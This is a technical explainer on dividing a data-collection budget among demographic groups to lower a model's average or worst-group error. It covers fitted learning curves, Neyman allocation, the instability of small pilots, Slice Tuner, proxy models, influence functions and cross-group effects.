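### The best shares

Suppose the developer wants the lowest error for the population as a whole, which is the average of the group errors weighted by each group's population share w_k. Examples cost the same from every group, and the exponents p and q are the same for every group. With N fixed, the split between groups affects only the first term. One more example from group k lowers the population error by about

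p × w_k σ_k² / n_k^(p+1)

At the best allocation this gain must be equal for all groups, since otherwise the developer could do better by swapping an example from a low-gain group for one from a high-gain group. So n_k^(p+1) is proportional to w_k σ_k², and

group k's share of the data is proportional to (w_k σ_k²)^(1/(p+1))

If a minority makes up 10% of the population and has the same σ as the majority, then with p = 1 the two groups' shares of the data are in the ratio √0.1 to √0.9, or 1 to 3, so the minority should get 25%. With p = 0.5 it should get about 19%. The table shows the first term of the error when p is 1, σ² is 1,000 and the developer collects 1,000 examples.

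| Minority's share of the data | Minority | Majority | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (proportional) | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 25% (best) | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% (equal) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Over-sampling the minority therefore lowers the average error even for a developer who gives minorities no extra weight, because the gains from additional examples fall so fast. Under proportional sampling the minority has a ninth as many examples as the majority, so with p = 1 its curve is 81 times as steep, which far more than offsets its weight of one ninth. The earlier example, in which performance was the square root of the number of examples, gave the opposite result because a square root flattens much more slowly. With a ninth as many examples, that curve would be only three times as steep, which is too little to offset the smaller weight.

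Rolf and colleagues prove that when σ is equal across K groups, every group with at most 1/K of the population should get at least its population share. Differences in σ can override this. In the example, the minority's best share falls back to 10% if the majority's σ² is nine times the minority's, and rises to 50% if the minority's σ² is nine times the majority's.

The simple formula no longer holds if the exponents differ between groups, because the best shares then depend on the size of the collection. Suppose two groups are equally large, and the first terms of their errors are 1/√n_1 and 10/n_2. Group 1 should get 52% of the data if there are 1,000 examples in total, but 79% if there are 100,000, because group 2's error has almost reached its floor by then. In Rolf and colleagues' fits to five datasets, the exponents often differed.

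### Neyman's rule for surveys

Statisticians have planned surveys in a similar way since 1934, when Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a sample between parts of a population. To estimate a population average as precisely as possible, a survey should sample each part in proportion to its population share times the standard deviation of the answers within it. If the standard deviations are equal, a 10% minority gets 10% of the interviews, whereas it gets 25% of the training data in the example above.

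The difference comes from how the errors combine. In a survey, an error in the minority's average is multiplied by 0.1 when it enters the national figure, and the variance of the national figure contains the square of that, 0.01. Errors in different groups can also cancel. In training, each group has to live with its own prediction error, and one group's bad predictions do not cancel another's. The population error counts the minority's error with a weight of 0.1, unsquared. With p = 1, the two quantities to minimise are

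- survey: the sum of w_k² S_k² / n_k, where S_k is the standard deviation of the answers
- training: the sum of w_k σ_k² / n_k

Setting the marginal gains equal gives shares proportional to w_k S_k in the first case and √w_k × σ_k in the second. Neyman's rule still applies to the test set. A developer can measure a finished model's population error most precisely by dividing the test examples among groups in proportion to each group's population share times the standard deviation of the errors within it.

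### The book-review pilot

Rolf and colleagues tried planning from a pilot on a model that predicts a book's star rating from the text of a review. The groups were two genres, history and fantasy. Each of ten trials went as follows:

1. Draw a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre.
2. Train models on subsets of the pilot with many different sizes and mixes, and fit the formula, with separate exponents for each genre.
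3. For a new sample of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 reviews (one to eight times the pilot), find the shares with the lowest forecast error for the worse-off genre.
4. Draw a new sample with those shares, train a model on it and test it.

On average over the trials, the fitted plan gave a lower worst-group error than equal or proportional sampling at every size, without raising the population error. But the plans varied greatly from one pilot to the next.

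| New sample | Suggested share for one genre, lowest to highest | Best share in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02% to 4% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% to 5% | 6% |
| 20,000 | 0.005% to 14% | 3% |
| 40,000 | 0.002% to 82% | 7% |

At the largest size, one pilot led to a plan with less than one review from the genre, and another led to a plan with 32,800.

The experiment was also easier than a real project would be, because the fits relied on error rates measured on a separate test set of 25,000 reviews. A developer with only the 5,000 pilot reviews would get much noisier measurements.

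### Why different curves fit the same points

To see how pilots from the same population can lead to such different plans, compare three hypothetical curves for the error rate of one group, in percent:

| Curve | 250 examples | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 100/n^0.5 | 26.3 | 24.5 | 23.2 | 22.0 | 21.4 | 20.5 |
| 17.6 + 45/n^0.3 | 26.2 | 24.6 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 21.1 | 19.5 |
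| 5.4 + 36/n^0.1 | 26.1 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 21.9 | 20.8 | 17.9 |

Up to 2,500 examples, the curves stay within 0.3 points of each other, which is less than the noise in most test results, but their floors are 20, 17.6 and 5.4. A curve that falls slowly to a low floor looks much like one that falls quickly to a high floor until the curve has nearly levelled off, and a small pilot usually ends long before that. Noise in a few measurements then determines which curve fits best.

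The predicted gain from more data also differs between the curves. At 2,500 examples, the next thousand would lower the error 1.8 times as much on the third curve as on the first. At 40,000 examples the ratio is 5, so long extrapolations are riskier than estimates of the next gain.

The full formula has five numbers for each group, so there are more ways for an error in one number to be offset by errors in the others. If every subset of the pilot had the same mix of groups, n_k would always be the same fraction of N, and with equal exponents no amount of data could separate the first term from the second. This is why the subsets in the book-review experiment varied in mix as well as size. Even when Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to the much larger full dataset, the floor for fantasy reviews came out as zero with a standard deviation of 0.72 stars. The exponent p was 0.02, so halving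 the first term would take 2^50 times as much data.

Researchers who forecast the performance of large language models use the same kind of formula and have the same problem. *Skaling* (2026) reports that the floor is hard to estimate because the other parameters shift to offset changes in it. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026), small changes in the data caused large shifts in the coefficients and exponents while the fitted curve stayed much the same.

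Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much forecasts can differ when several fits match the same data well. They took four published sets of training runs and used the standard method to fit a formula with five adjustable numbers to each. Then they searched for other fits that matched the data at least as well, and extended them to 300 times the largest amount of computing in the data. The fits' estimates of the computing needed to reach a given performance differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of the difference arose because the standard method had missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of 75.

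To address this, they report the full range of forecasts. Their algorithm divides the possible parameter values into boxes, discards every box that provably contains no good fit, and computes bounds on the forecasts from the rest. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) instead trains a neural network on artificial curves so that it can estimate a forecast's uncertainty from a few points. Both methods depend on assumptions about the shapes a curve can take, so a curve of another shape can still surprise a developer.

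### Curves that no formula fits

Some groups' errors do not follow the formula at all. Alloula and colleagues fitted it to a model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with men and women as the groups. For women, the estimate of τ was about 3,100 with a standard deviation of 13,700, probably because the model's performance for each sex hardly depended on that sex's share of the data. If σ is close to zero, changing the exponent p barely changes the predicted loss, so nearly any value of p fits. The fitted σ was 0 for women and 278 for men, but with 10,000 X-rays of men, even a σ of 278 adds less than 0.001 to the model's loss.

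The straight lines they used instead are more stable but can't provide a complete plan. A weighted sum of straight lines is also a straight line, so its highest point is at one end, where all the data comes from one group. A line can still show whether a group's share matters and which way to move next. Alloula and colleagues warn that a precise target, such as 35% women and 65% men, would probably be unreliable.

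Other learning curves change direction. In 4.4% of the curves that Yan and colleagues measured, error rose to a peak before falling again, and in 7.1% it ended higher than it had been with less data. For linear discriminant analysis, a standard method, the peak came when the number of examples was about equal to the number of facts recorded about each one. A developer whose pilot ended there would conclude that more data does harm. When Yan and colleagues fitted power laws to the curves, the typical squared error was more than ten times as large for curves that rose at some point as for those that never did.

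### What a wrong plan costs

An unstable learning curve doesn't always lead to a bad plan. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (Ye, Zhao and Wang, 2025) studied how to divide a set of human-labelled wine reviews between training a language model to predict ratings and correcting the model's remaining errors. Across repeated fits, the curve's coefficient ranged from 10 to 64 and its floor from 1.0 to 2.4. But the best share of reviews to use for training stayed between 9.4% and 10.7%, because the changes in the fitted values largely offset each other.

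Fits to a single run at each of four small sizes were less stable. With 1,000 labelled reviews to divide, they gave training shares ranging from 10% to 28%. The final estimate was still at most about 10% less precise than it could have been, because precision changes little near the best share.

The same is true of a population's average error. In the earlier example with a 10% minority, any minority share between 15% and 40% keeps the first term of the population error within 10% of its minimum. The term becomes much larger only at extreme shares. For example, a minority share of 1% would make it nearly seven times its minimum.

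Mistakes in dividing the data matter more when the goal is to minimize the worst-off group's error than when it is to minimize the average error. If two groups are equally large and have identical curves (p = 1), an even split is best for either goal. A 40:60 split raises the first term of the average error by 4% and the first term of the worst-off group's error by 25%. The average changes little because one group gains most of what the other loses, but the worst-off group's error rises with every example taken from it. The book-review experiment aimed to minimize the worst-off group's error.

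In a field experiment, an economist comparing treated and untreated people can use Neyman's rule to assign more people to whichever of the two has more variable outcomes. But the economist has to estimate the standard deviations of those outcomes from a pilot. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) showed that when the pilot is very small, the rule can give less precise results than an even split, particularly if the true standard deviations are similar or a few outcomes are extreme.

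Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, simulated designs based on four real experiments. An even split never raised the variance of the result by more than 5.6% over the best allocation. With a pilot of 30 people, Neyman's rule gave an infinite average loss in six of nine cases. This is because everyone in one half of the pilot can have the same outcome, in which case the estimated standard deviation for that half is zero and the rule assigns nobody to it in the main experiment.

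Yamin proposes a more cautious rule, which applies Neyman's formula to the midpoint of each standard deviation's confidence interval. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and the pilot estimates standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.10 for the experiment's two arms, with intervals of 0.10 to 0.50 and 0 to 0.40. The usual method applies the formula to the estimates themselves and would put 75% of people in the first arm. The midpoints are 0.30 and 0.20, so the cautious rule puts 60% there. As the pilot grows and the intervals shrink, the two rules converge. In the simulations, the cautious rule was never noticeably worse than an even split.

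A developer can be similarly cautious with learning curves by starting from a default such as equal sampling and moving away from it only as far as all the well-fitting curves support.

### Planning once or in rounds

A single plan from a pilot is reasonable if the main collection will be at most a few times as large as the pilot and the goal is a low average error. Even with the harder goal in the book-review experiment, every suggested share was within 6 percentage points of the best share when the new sample was the same size as the pilot or twice as large. Planning once may also be the only option, for example if recruiters can visit each region only once more. The developer should then set a minimum for every group, which rules out the most damaging plans.

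Two other steps make the fit more reliable. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of such forecasts for language models, finds that fitting fewer numbers at a time is usually more stable. A developer might therefore assume the same exponent for all groups unless the data clearly contradicts it. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) notes that forecasts from pilots vary in accuracy and that adding similar data from elsewhere has improved them. The pilot also has to resemble the data collected later. If its members are volunteers from one city, the curves may not apply to people recruited in other ways.

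Collecting data in rounds and refitting the curves after each one, as *Slice Tuner* does, is safer when the full collection will be many times the size of the pilot or is meant to help the worst-off group. Doubling the data is often enough to correct a bad forecast. At 5,000 examples, the first and third curves in the table differ by about 0.6 points, twice their largest gap in the pilot, so a developer with a large test set could begin to tell them apart before spending the rest of the budget. Working in rounds is also the only protection against a curve that changes direction after the pilot ends, because no measurement in the pilot would reveal the change.

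## How much computing does the method need, and how can it be reduced?

Refitting the learning curves after every round of collection protects a developer against bad forecasts, but each refit requires training more models. The number of models depends mainly on how the developer estimates the gains.

### Counting the training runs

Suppose a developer has one model for eight groups and buys 4,000 examples in 40 steps of 100. The plain greedy rule takes one training run per step, plus a few at the start, for a total of just over 40. It needs only one run per step because the developer estimates each gain from measurements made at earlier steps.

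A more thorough developer could measure every group's gain again before each purchase. For each group, this means training five models, each on a different-sized subset of that group's data plus all the data from the other groups. With eight groups, that takes 8 × 5 = 40 runs per step. If the developer also repeats each run with five seeds to average out training noise, the number rises to 200. The table assumes that a run takes ten minutes on a machine that costs $2 an hour.

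| Way of estimating the gains | Runs per step | Total runs | Time on one machine | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier measurements only | 1 | 40 | 7 hours | $13 |
| Five subsets per group | 40 | 1,600 | 11 days | $533 |
| Five subsets per group, five seeds | 200 | 8,000 | 56 days | $2,667 |

Using more machines saves time but not money. The purchases have to happen in order, but the 40 runs before each one don't depend on each other, so a developer with 40 machines could finish all 1,600 runs in seven hours.

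### Slice Tuner

*Slice Tuner*, the main early system for this problem, needs far fewer runs. Its developers, Tae and Whang, measure performance by loss, an error score that also penalises confident wrong answers. The system works as follows:

1. Train models on random subsets of the data, usually of ten different sizes, and measure each group's loss.
2. Fit a power law, loss = b · n^(−a), to each group's results. Larger subsets count more in the fit because their losses are less noisy.
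3. Find the purchases that give the best forecast for the whole remaining budget.
4. Buy all or part of that plan, then start again with the larger dataset.

The power law has no floor, because such a curve fits better until the gains begin to level off. In the third step, let L_k be the forecast loss of group k after the purchases and A the current average loss. The best plan minimises

(L_1 + … + L_K) + λ × [max(0, L_1/A − 1) + … + max(0, L_K/A − 1)]

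The first part is the total loss, and the second is a penalty for groups whose loss is above the current average, A. Lowering a group's loss by one unit improves the score by 1 if its loss is below A, and by 1 + λ/A if it is above. With λ at 1 and A at 0.5, worse-off groups count three times as much. Because A stays fixed during the calculation, improving any group never worsens a plan's score, so the penalty doesn't reward levelling down. The problem is also convex, so standard software can find the best plan quickly.

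Tae and Whang tested the system on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, using the ten types of clothing as groups. They measured unfairness as the average distance between a group's loss and the loss on all the data. Raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced unfairness from 0.160 to 0.112 but raised the loss from 0.284 to 0.317.

Tae and Whang limit how much the developer can change the ratio between the largest and smallest group sizes before refitting the curves. They expected the fitted curves to become unreliable when this ratio shifts, because data from one group can then change the results for others. Suppose two groups have 10 examples each and the plan is to buy 10 more for the first and 40 more for the second. The ratio would rise from 1 to 50/20 = 2.5. If the limit is a change of 1, the developer buys only half the plan, 5 examples for the first group and 20 for the second, which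 brings the ratio to 30/15 = 2. The developer then refits the curves and makes a new plan for the remaining money.

### One set of runs for all groups

With ten groups, ten subset sizes and five rounds of fitting, using separate subsets for each group would take 10 × 10 × 5 = 500 training runs. *Slice Tuner* takes the same fraction of every group at once, for example 30% of each, and trains a single model. Testing that model on each group gives one point on each of the ten curves, so 50 runs are enough. In the example with eight groups, this would cut 1,600 runs to 200.

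The shortcut assumes that a group's results depend only on its own data. When other groups' data also helps, the shortcut overstates how much the group gains from its own. In the satellite example, suppose the developer has 200 images from each of the four countries and adds one more from each. Country 1's performance rises by 0.049, but only 0.026 of that comes from its own image.

This does little harm if groups help each other about equally. One more image from country 1 raises the four performances by 0.050 in total, close to the shortcut's 0.049. But the shortcut undervalues a group whose data helps other groups but that gains little from theirs. Refitting the curves as the mix changes doesn't fix this, because each new fit relies on the same assumption.

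On the clothing pictures, the shortcut reduced the running time from 20,275 to 1,847 seconds with little change in loss or unfairness. This test started with 200 examples per group and had a budget of 2,000 more. Loss was 0.346, compared with 0.351 for separate subsets, and unfairness was 0.164, compared with 0.159. The time fell by slightly more than a factor of ten because the models also trained on smaller datasets.

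### What updating adds

Tae and Whang also tested updating against a single plan that spends the whole budget at once. The table shows the results for the most cautious version of updating, which refits most often. The results cover the clothing pictures, face photographs grouped by race and gender, and census records grouped the same way.

| Dataset | Rounds of updating | Loss: single plan | Loss: updating | Unfairness: single plan | Unfairness: updating |
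|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 9 | 0.327 | 0.300 | 0.174 | 0.134 |
| Faces | 2 | 0.578 | 0.572 | 0.077 | 0.069 |
| Census | 3 | 0.253 | 0.251 | 0.094 | 0.093 |

The single plan for clothing added 2,203 examples of one type, while the plans with updating added 1,239 to 1,495. A less cautious version with four rounds did almost as well as the one with nine, with a loss of 0.302 and the same unfairness. Updating helped much less with the two datasets with demographic groups, so a developer who can collect only once may not lose much.

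Even when each type of clothing started with only 30 examples, *Slice Tuner* did better than buying equal numbers of each type. After 500 purchases, its loss was 0.475 instead of 0.508, and its unfairness was 0.259 instead of 0.302. The fitted curves were unreliable, but they still showed roughly which groups had high losses and improved quickly with more data.

However, the system measured those losses on 500 separate examples per group, almost 17 times as many as it had for training. That made 5,000 across the ten groups, ten times as many as the budget could buy. A developer with 530 examples from a group would train on most of them, and one with only 30 couldn't measure the losses nearly as well. The test therefore shows that poor curves can be useful when the losses are measured well.

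In the face experiment, Tae and Whang collected real data by paying crowdworkers 4 cents for each new photograph of a person of a given race and gender. The payment was the same for every group, but finding a photograph took 68 seconds on average for Black men and 105 seconds for Indian women. The plan based its costs on these times, so it assigned a photograph of an Indian woman 1.5 times the cost of one of a Black man. The researchers also had to remove duplicates and photographs of the wrong group.

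### Smaller stand-in models

A developer can also reduce the computing each run needs by training a smaller model and assuming that the same data would most improve the full-sized one. The best evidence on this comes from language models, whose developers decide what share of the training text to take from each source, such as computer code or web pages on a certain topic. Many train dozens of small models on different mixtures, fit a formula to the results and choose the mixture with the best predicted performance.

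Chen, Murray and colleagues (*Olmix*, 2026) compared small models with models of 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained on the same mixtures. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two models rank the mixtures identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was about 0.9 for small models with at least 15 million parameters, but 0.73 for those with 1 million.

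The number of small models needed grew in proportion to the number of sources. With m sources, Chen, Murray and colleagues recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs, which is 27 for eight sources and 75 for 24. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the amount of training text. Each of their small models had 30 million parameters and was trained on 3 billion tokens (pieces of words), while the full models were trained on 100 billion. A small model therefore took about 1/1,100 as much computing as a full one, and 75 small models take about 7% as much.

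When a new source is added, the developer can keep the existing sources in fixed proportions to one another and work out only the new source's share. With eight old sources and one new one, this lowers the recommended minimum from 30 runs to 9, because the old sources count as one. Over five changes to the set of sources, this approach took 74% fewer runs than recalculating every share each time, and kept 95% of the improvement. It works less well if the new source affects the same tasks as the old ones.

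*Domain2Vec* (2025) also reports that the ranking of mixtures hardly changed between models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. But *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker agreement when the larger model's settings were tuned separately for each dataset, as developers do in practice. The project included more than 20,000 training runs and compared 23 ways of assembling training text. With standard settings, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. For text from many individual sources, it was close to zero or negative.

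That last result matters most here, because a developer choosing between groups needs each group's performance as well as the average. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each update. A slightly higher rate can reverse the ranking of two datasets. When they trained the small models with a much lower rate than usual, the correlation for overall loss rose above 0.92, and the correlations for nearly all the individual sources improved.

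Even a high correlation may not be enough for the greedy rule, because a stand-in that ranks very different datasets correctly may still fail to rank datasets that differ by only one step. The mixtures in *Domain2Vec* differed by at least 20 percentage points, whereas one step in the example with eight groups adds only 2.5% of the examples. Small models are also less flexible, so their performance on a group with complicated patterns may level off early, even though the full model would keep improving.

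As a safeguard, the developer can use the small stand-in models only to shortlist groups. If they pick the two most promising of eight groups, the developer can estimate the gains from just those two with the full model, which takes 10 full-sized runs per step instead of 40.

Merging avoids training a model for every mixture. The developer trains one model on each source, then averages the models' parameters, weighting each model by its source's share of the mixture. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that merged models recovered up to 85% of the capability of models trained on the actual mixtures. Merging helps the developer choose shares of existing data, but it can't directly show how much more data from a group would help, because the merged models come only from training on existing data.

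### Larger batches and shorter runs

Buying data in larger batches reduces the number of runs in proportion. Hasan and Pradhan (2024), in *Selective Data Expansion for Model Performance*, varied the batch size for a model that predicts income from census records. Their goal was for men and women to receive favourable predictions equally often. Batches of up to 30% of the budget worked about as well as small ones, but with batches of 50%, the two purchases overshot and reversed the bias. In the example with eight groups, batches of 30% would mean four purchases instead of 40. The test covers a single dataset and a goal that doesn't reward accuracy, so it is weak support for using batches this large elsewhere.

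A developer can also save time by continuing to train the previous model after each purchase instead of starting from scratch. If a full run makes 20 passes through the data and an update makes two, the update takes about a tenth of the time. But the model will have trained on the earliest examples many more times than the latest ones, so its performance partly depends on the order of purchases. Tae and Whang considered a version of this and decided against it because later runs might need different learning rates. A developer who uses it should occasionally train from scratch to check that the groups rank in the same order.

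With a neural network, the developer can also retrain only the last layer. The earlier layers turn each photograph or recording into a list of numbers, and the last layer makes a prediction from that list. Because the earlier layers stay fixed, the developer can calculate each list once and store it, so a new run may take seconds.

Wang and colleagues provide some theoretical support for retraining only the last layer. They prove that, in networks with random, fixed early layers, training a wide enough last layer at a low enough learning rate will probably rank two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide network would. The proof doesn't cover networks whose early layers also learn from the new data. If the early layers discard a distinction between two sounds in some accent, for example, retraining only the last layer will show little gain from more recordings, even if retraining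 the whole network would show a large one.

### Influence functions

Influence functions let the developer estimate the effect of adding an example without retraining the model. The developer calculates how the example would shift the model's parameters and how that shift would change the loss on the test set. The developer then averages this change over a sample of a group's examples to estimate the gain from one more example from that group.

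This sample has to come from outside the training set. When training has minimised the average loss exactly, the estimated influences of all the training examples add up to zero. If the developer used those examples to estimate the gain for a model trained on a single group, the estimate would be zero however much new data would help.

The usual way to estimate a batch's effect is to add up the influences of its examples. This ignores overlap, since two nearly identical recordings teach a model little more than one. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction. If s is the total shift in the parameters from a batch, then

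change in test loss ≈ g·s + ½ sᵀHs

where g is the slope of the test loss with respect to the parameters, and H is its curvature. The first term is the usual sum. The second is positive for examples that shift the model in similar ways, so it reduces the estimated benefit.

Suppose the estimated change in loss from adding m very similar examples is −m + 0.002m². For 100 examples, the first term alone predicts that the loss will fall by 100 units, while the full formula predicts 80. The full formula also predicts a fall of 80 for 400 examples, a sign that the shift has become too large for the approximation.

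Heo and colleagues compared both estimates with actual retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, using batches of similar examples. The simple sum's rank correlation with the true effects ranged from strong to almost zero. The correction raised the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67.

They also used the estimates to select 5% of about 270,000 examples for training a language model with 8 billion parameters. The average score on seven tasks was 57.3 with the simple sum, 63.0 with random selection and 66.9 with the correction. A batch from one demographic group may be less repetitive than these test batches, but the developer can't assume that its examples are independent.

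Influence estimates also vary between training runs, so an example can seem critical in one run and irrelevant in the next (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025, *f-INE*). Averaging over many examples from a group reduces this variation only if the examples' errors don't all change together.

The safest way to use influence functions is probably to suggest examples to add, then check them by retraining the model. Hasan and Pradhan split a pool of available examples into clusters, choose a cluster with a bandit method, and take the examples from it with the highest estimated influence on fairness. They retrain the model with this batch and keep it only if the gap in favourable predictions shrinks. On the three datasets they examined most closely, this closed the gap almost completely after adding 4 to 8% of the pool. Using influence alone, without the bandit method, reversed the bias on one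 dataset and lowered accuracy by nearly 23% on another, because it kept selecting similar examples from the same group.

Checking each batch this way is cheap only if the developer already has the examples, because rejecting a purchased batch doesn't recover the money spent on it. Hasan and Pradhan report that the method ran faster than the others they tested, including *Slice Tuner*, but their running times exclude the calculations done in advance.

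### When data costs more than computing

Better estimates are worth paying for if they save more on data than they cost in computing. On a mix of clothing and handwritten digit images, Tae and Whang found that simpler rules needed 15 to 100% more data to reach the same loss. If the 4,000 examples for the eight groups cost $1 each, a similar saving would be worth $600 to $4,000.

With ten-minute runs, the 200 runs of the shared-fraction shortcut cost about $67, which is worthwhile. Using separate subsets for every group costs $533, which barely pays for itself if savings are at the low end of the range, and repeating those runs with five seeds is worthwhile only near the high end. If each example is instead a medical scan that a specialist labels for $50, even a 15% saving is worth $30,000, more than ten times the cost of the most thorough method.

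The plain greedy rule can cost more than it saves when the model is expensive to train. If one run costs $500, the rule's 40 runs cost $20,000, five times as much as the data. Even the largest possible saving on data would pay for only eight runs, so the developer should plan in one or two rounds, rely on smaller models, or buy more data from every group.

Developers of large language models are often in this position, because they already have most of their text and spend heavily on training. Small stand-in runs can then save much more computing than they use. In Chen, Murray and colleagues' final test, with 64 sources, the best mixture found by reusing earlier proportions needed a third of the training steps to match the performance of the sources' natural proportions. The recommended minimum of 195 small runs for that many sources would use less than a fifth of the computing of one full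 run.

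## What happens when one group's data changes the results for others?

When one model serves every group, adding a batch of data from one group can raise or lower the model's performance on others. Shortcuts such as *Slice Tuner*'s leave out these effects, so a developer who uses one may collect data from the wrong group.

### A table of who helps whom

This hypothetical table has a row for each group the developer could buy data from and a column for each group whose accuracy might change. Each entry is the change in the column group's accuracy, in percentage points, from adding one batch of the row group's data.

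| Batch from | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | +1.0 | 0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| Group 2 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

Ranking the groups by how much each batch helps its own group puts group 1 first, then group 3, then group 2. Ranking them by row sum reverses this order. The greedy rule multiplies each entry by the weight of its column's group, then sums each row. If group 1 has a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, the sums become 2.3, 1.9 and 0.8, and group 1 becomes the best purchase.

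Cai and colleagues fit a line through five measurements of a group's performance against the number of examples from that same group, so their method estimates only the diagonal of this table. That was enough for their polygenic risk scores because each group had its own model. With a shared model, the developer can estimate a whole row from each purchase, without extra training, by recording the change in every group's performance.

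Summing a row makes the estimate noisier. With eight groups and independent, equally large errors, the sum's standard error is 2.8 times that of a single entry. When most cross-group effects are close to zero, including them all can make the ranking less reliable. To reduce the noise, the developer can average each entry over several purchases or shrink small entries towards zero.

### Help, harm and no difference

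One group's data helps another when the two share features that the model has to learn. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on text that was half Chinese. The other half was almost all Spanish for one model and almost all Japanese for the other. Japanese improved the results on Chinese text much more than Spanish did. The researchers attribute this to the large overlap in vocabulary between Japanese and Chinese.

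Sometimes it makes no difference which group an example comes from, because the model's internal representation doesn't depend on group membership. Alloula and colleagues trained a model on red and green pictures of handwritten digits to tell odd digits from even ones, a task for which colour is irrelevant. Its accuracy on red digits stayed about the same whether the training pictures were red or green. But when they left the digits below 5 out of the training data, accuracy on those digits dropped sharply, since a model can't learn that 3 is odd from pictures of 7.

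Adding data from one group can harm another when the two need different decision boundaries. Suppose a model labels patients as ill if a blood test is above some threshold, and the results are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in each group. In group 1 everyone above 5 is ill, and in group 2 everyone above 7. With 600 training examples from group 1 and 500 from group 2, a threshold of 5 makes the fewest errors. The model is then right for everyone in group 1 and wrong for 20% of group 2. If the developer buys 200 more examples from group 2, the best threshold becomes 7, and the model is wrong for 20% of group 1 instead. A model that uses each patient's group could avoid this harm by applying a separate threshold to each group.

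New data can also change the base rate, which is the share of training examples with the outcome. If many patients die at the hospital that supplies the new data, the model may predict too many deaths elsewhere. It may also learn to recognise the hospital and treat that as a sign that a patient will die. *When More is Less* (2023) reports that adding a second hospital's data lowered the accuracy for the worst-off group in 43% of cases, even though the test patients came from the added hospital, and attributes the losses to misleading patterns of this kind.

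Rolf and colleagues found a similar effect in photographs of skin lesions from several medical studies. The largest study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images (44%), and all of its lesions were benign. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random malignant lesion higher than a random benign one. On images from the other studies, AUROC rose from 0.890 to 0.905 when they left SONIC out of the training data.

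More generally, leaving out studies with few malignant lesions tended to improve results on studies with many, which suggests that the difference in base rates was partly responsible. The model may also have learned a shortcut from SONIC. If patches appear mainly beside benign lesions, a model can learn to look for a patch instead of examining the lesion. For their main analysis, Rolf and colleagues removed images that contained patches, which had much the same effect on the training set as leaving out SONIC. The improvement of 0.015 is small and comes from one dataset, but it contradicts the assumption in their formula that other groups' data never does harm.

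### How much a group's share matters

Alloula and colleagues ran the most detailed test of when a group's share of the data matters. Besides the digits, they used chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments, and they split each dataset into two groups in several ways. For each split, they built 11 training sets of the same size, raising one group's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. At each share, they fine-tuned each of three pre-trained models on three random selections of data, which gave nine models.

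The lines fitted to each group's accuracy had slopes from zero to the 14-point rise mentioned earlier. The table gives some of the slopes for models in which all layers could change. Each slope is in percentage points over the whole range of shares, averaged over the two groups in the division.

| Dataset | Most sensitive division | Sex | Age | Random halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 3.4 (front or side view) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
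| Skin lesions | 12.9 (source of the image) | 5.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 |
| Online comments | 9.4 (mentions sexual orientation or not) | 2.3 (mentions gender or not) | – | 0.8 |

The true slope for random halves is zero, so the last column shows that noise alone can produce a slope of about one point. By that standard, neither sex nor age clearly mattered for the chest X-rays. When Alloula and colleagues retrained only the last layer, no slope exceeded 2 points.

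The relation was nearly linear, but the models' loss changed about twice as fast when a group's share was below 10% or above 90% as it did over the whole range. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, saw a similar pattern in census records, where changing a group's share had little effect except near 0 and 100%. A developer who has no data from a group therefore has a good reason to collect some, even if the group's share hardly matters after that.

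Common rules of thumb did not reliably identify the sensitive groups. A group's rarity in the pre-training data had no statistically significant correlation with its sensitivity in any of the three datasets. The pre-trained model's accuracy for a group correlated with sensitivity for chest X-rays (0.52) and comments (0.93), but not for skin lesions (0.06). A developer therefore can't assume that a group will benefit from a larger share of the data just because it is rare or the model is less accurate for it.

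### Separation inside the model

Alloula and colleagues propose a different predictor, which is how much the pre-trained model separates the two groups. If the earlier layers pass similar lists of numbers to the last layer for both groups, the last layer can learn the same thing from either group's data.

To measure the separation, they compare people who have the same correct answer, such as men and women who both have fluid around the lungs. Otherwise a difference in disease rates could look like a difference in representation. For each number in the list, they divide the possible values into ranges and calculate the total variation distance:

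TV = ½ × (|p_1 − q_1| + |p_2 − q_2| + …)

Here p_1 and q_1 are the shares of the two groups that fall in the first range, and so on. Suppose 50% of men fall in a low range, 30% in a middle range and 20% in a high range, compared with 40%, 30% and 30% of women. The distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. It is 0 if the groups have the same share in every range and 1 if no range contains members of both. Alloula and colleagues use 50 ranges and average the distances over all the numbers in the list.

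They also prove a limit on how much a group's share can matter. Take two last layers, trained on data with different shares of each group but using the same fixed representation. If the distance between the groups is at most ε for each correct answer, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

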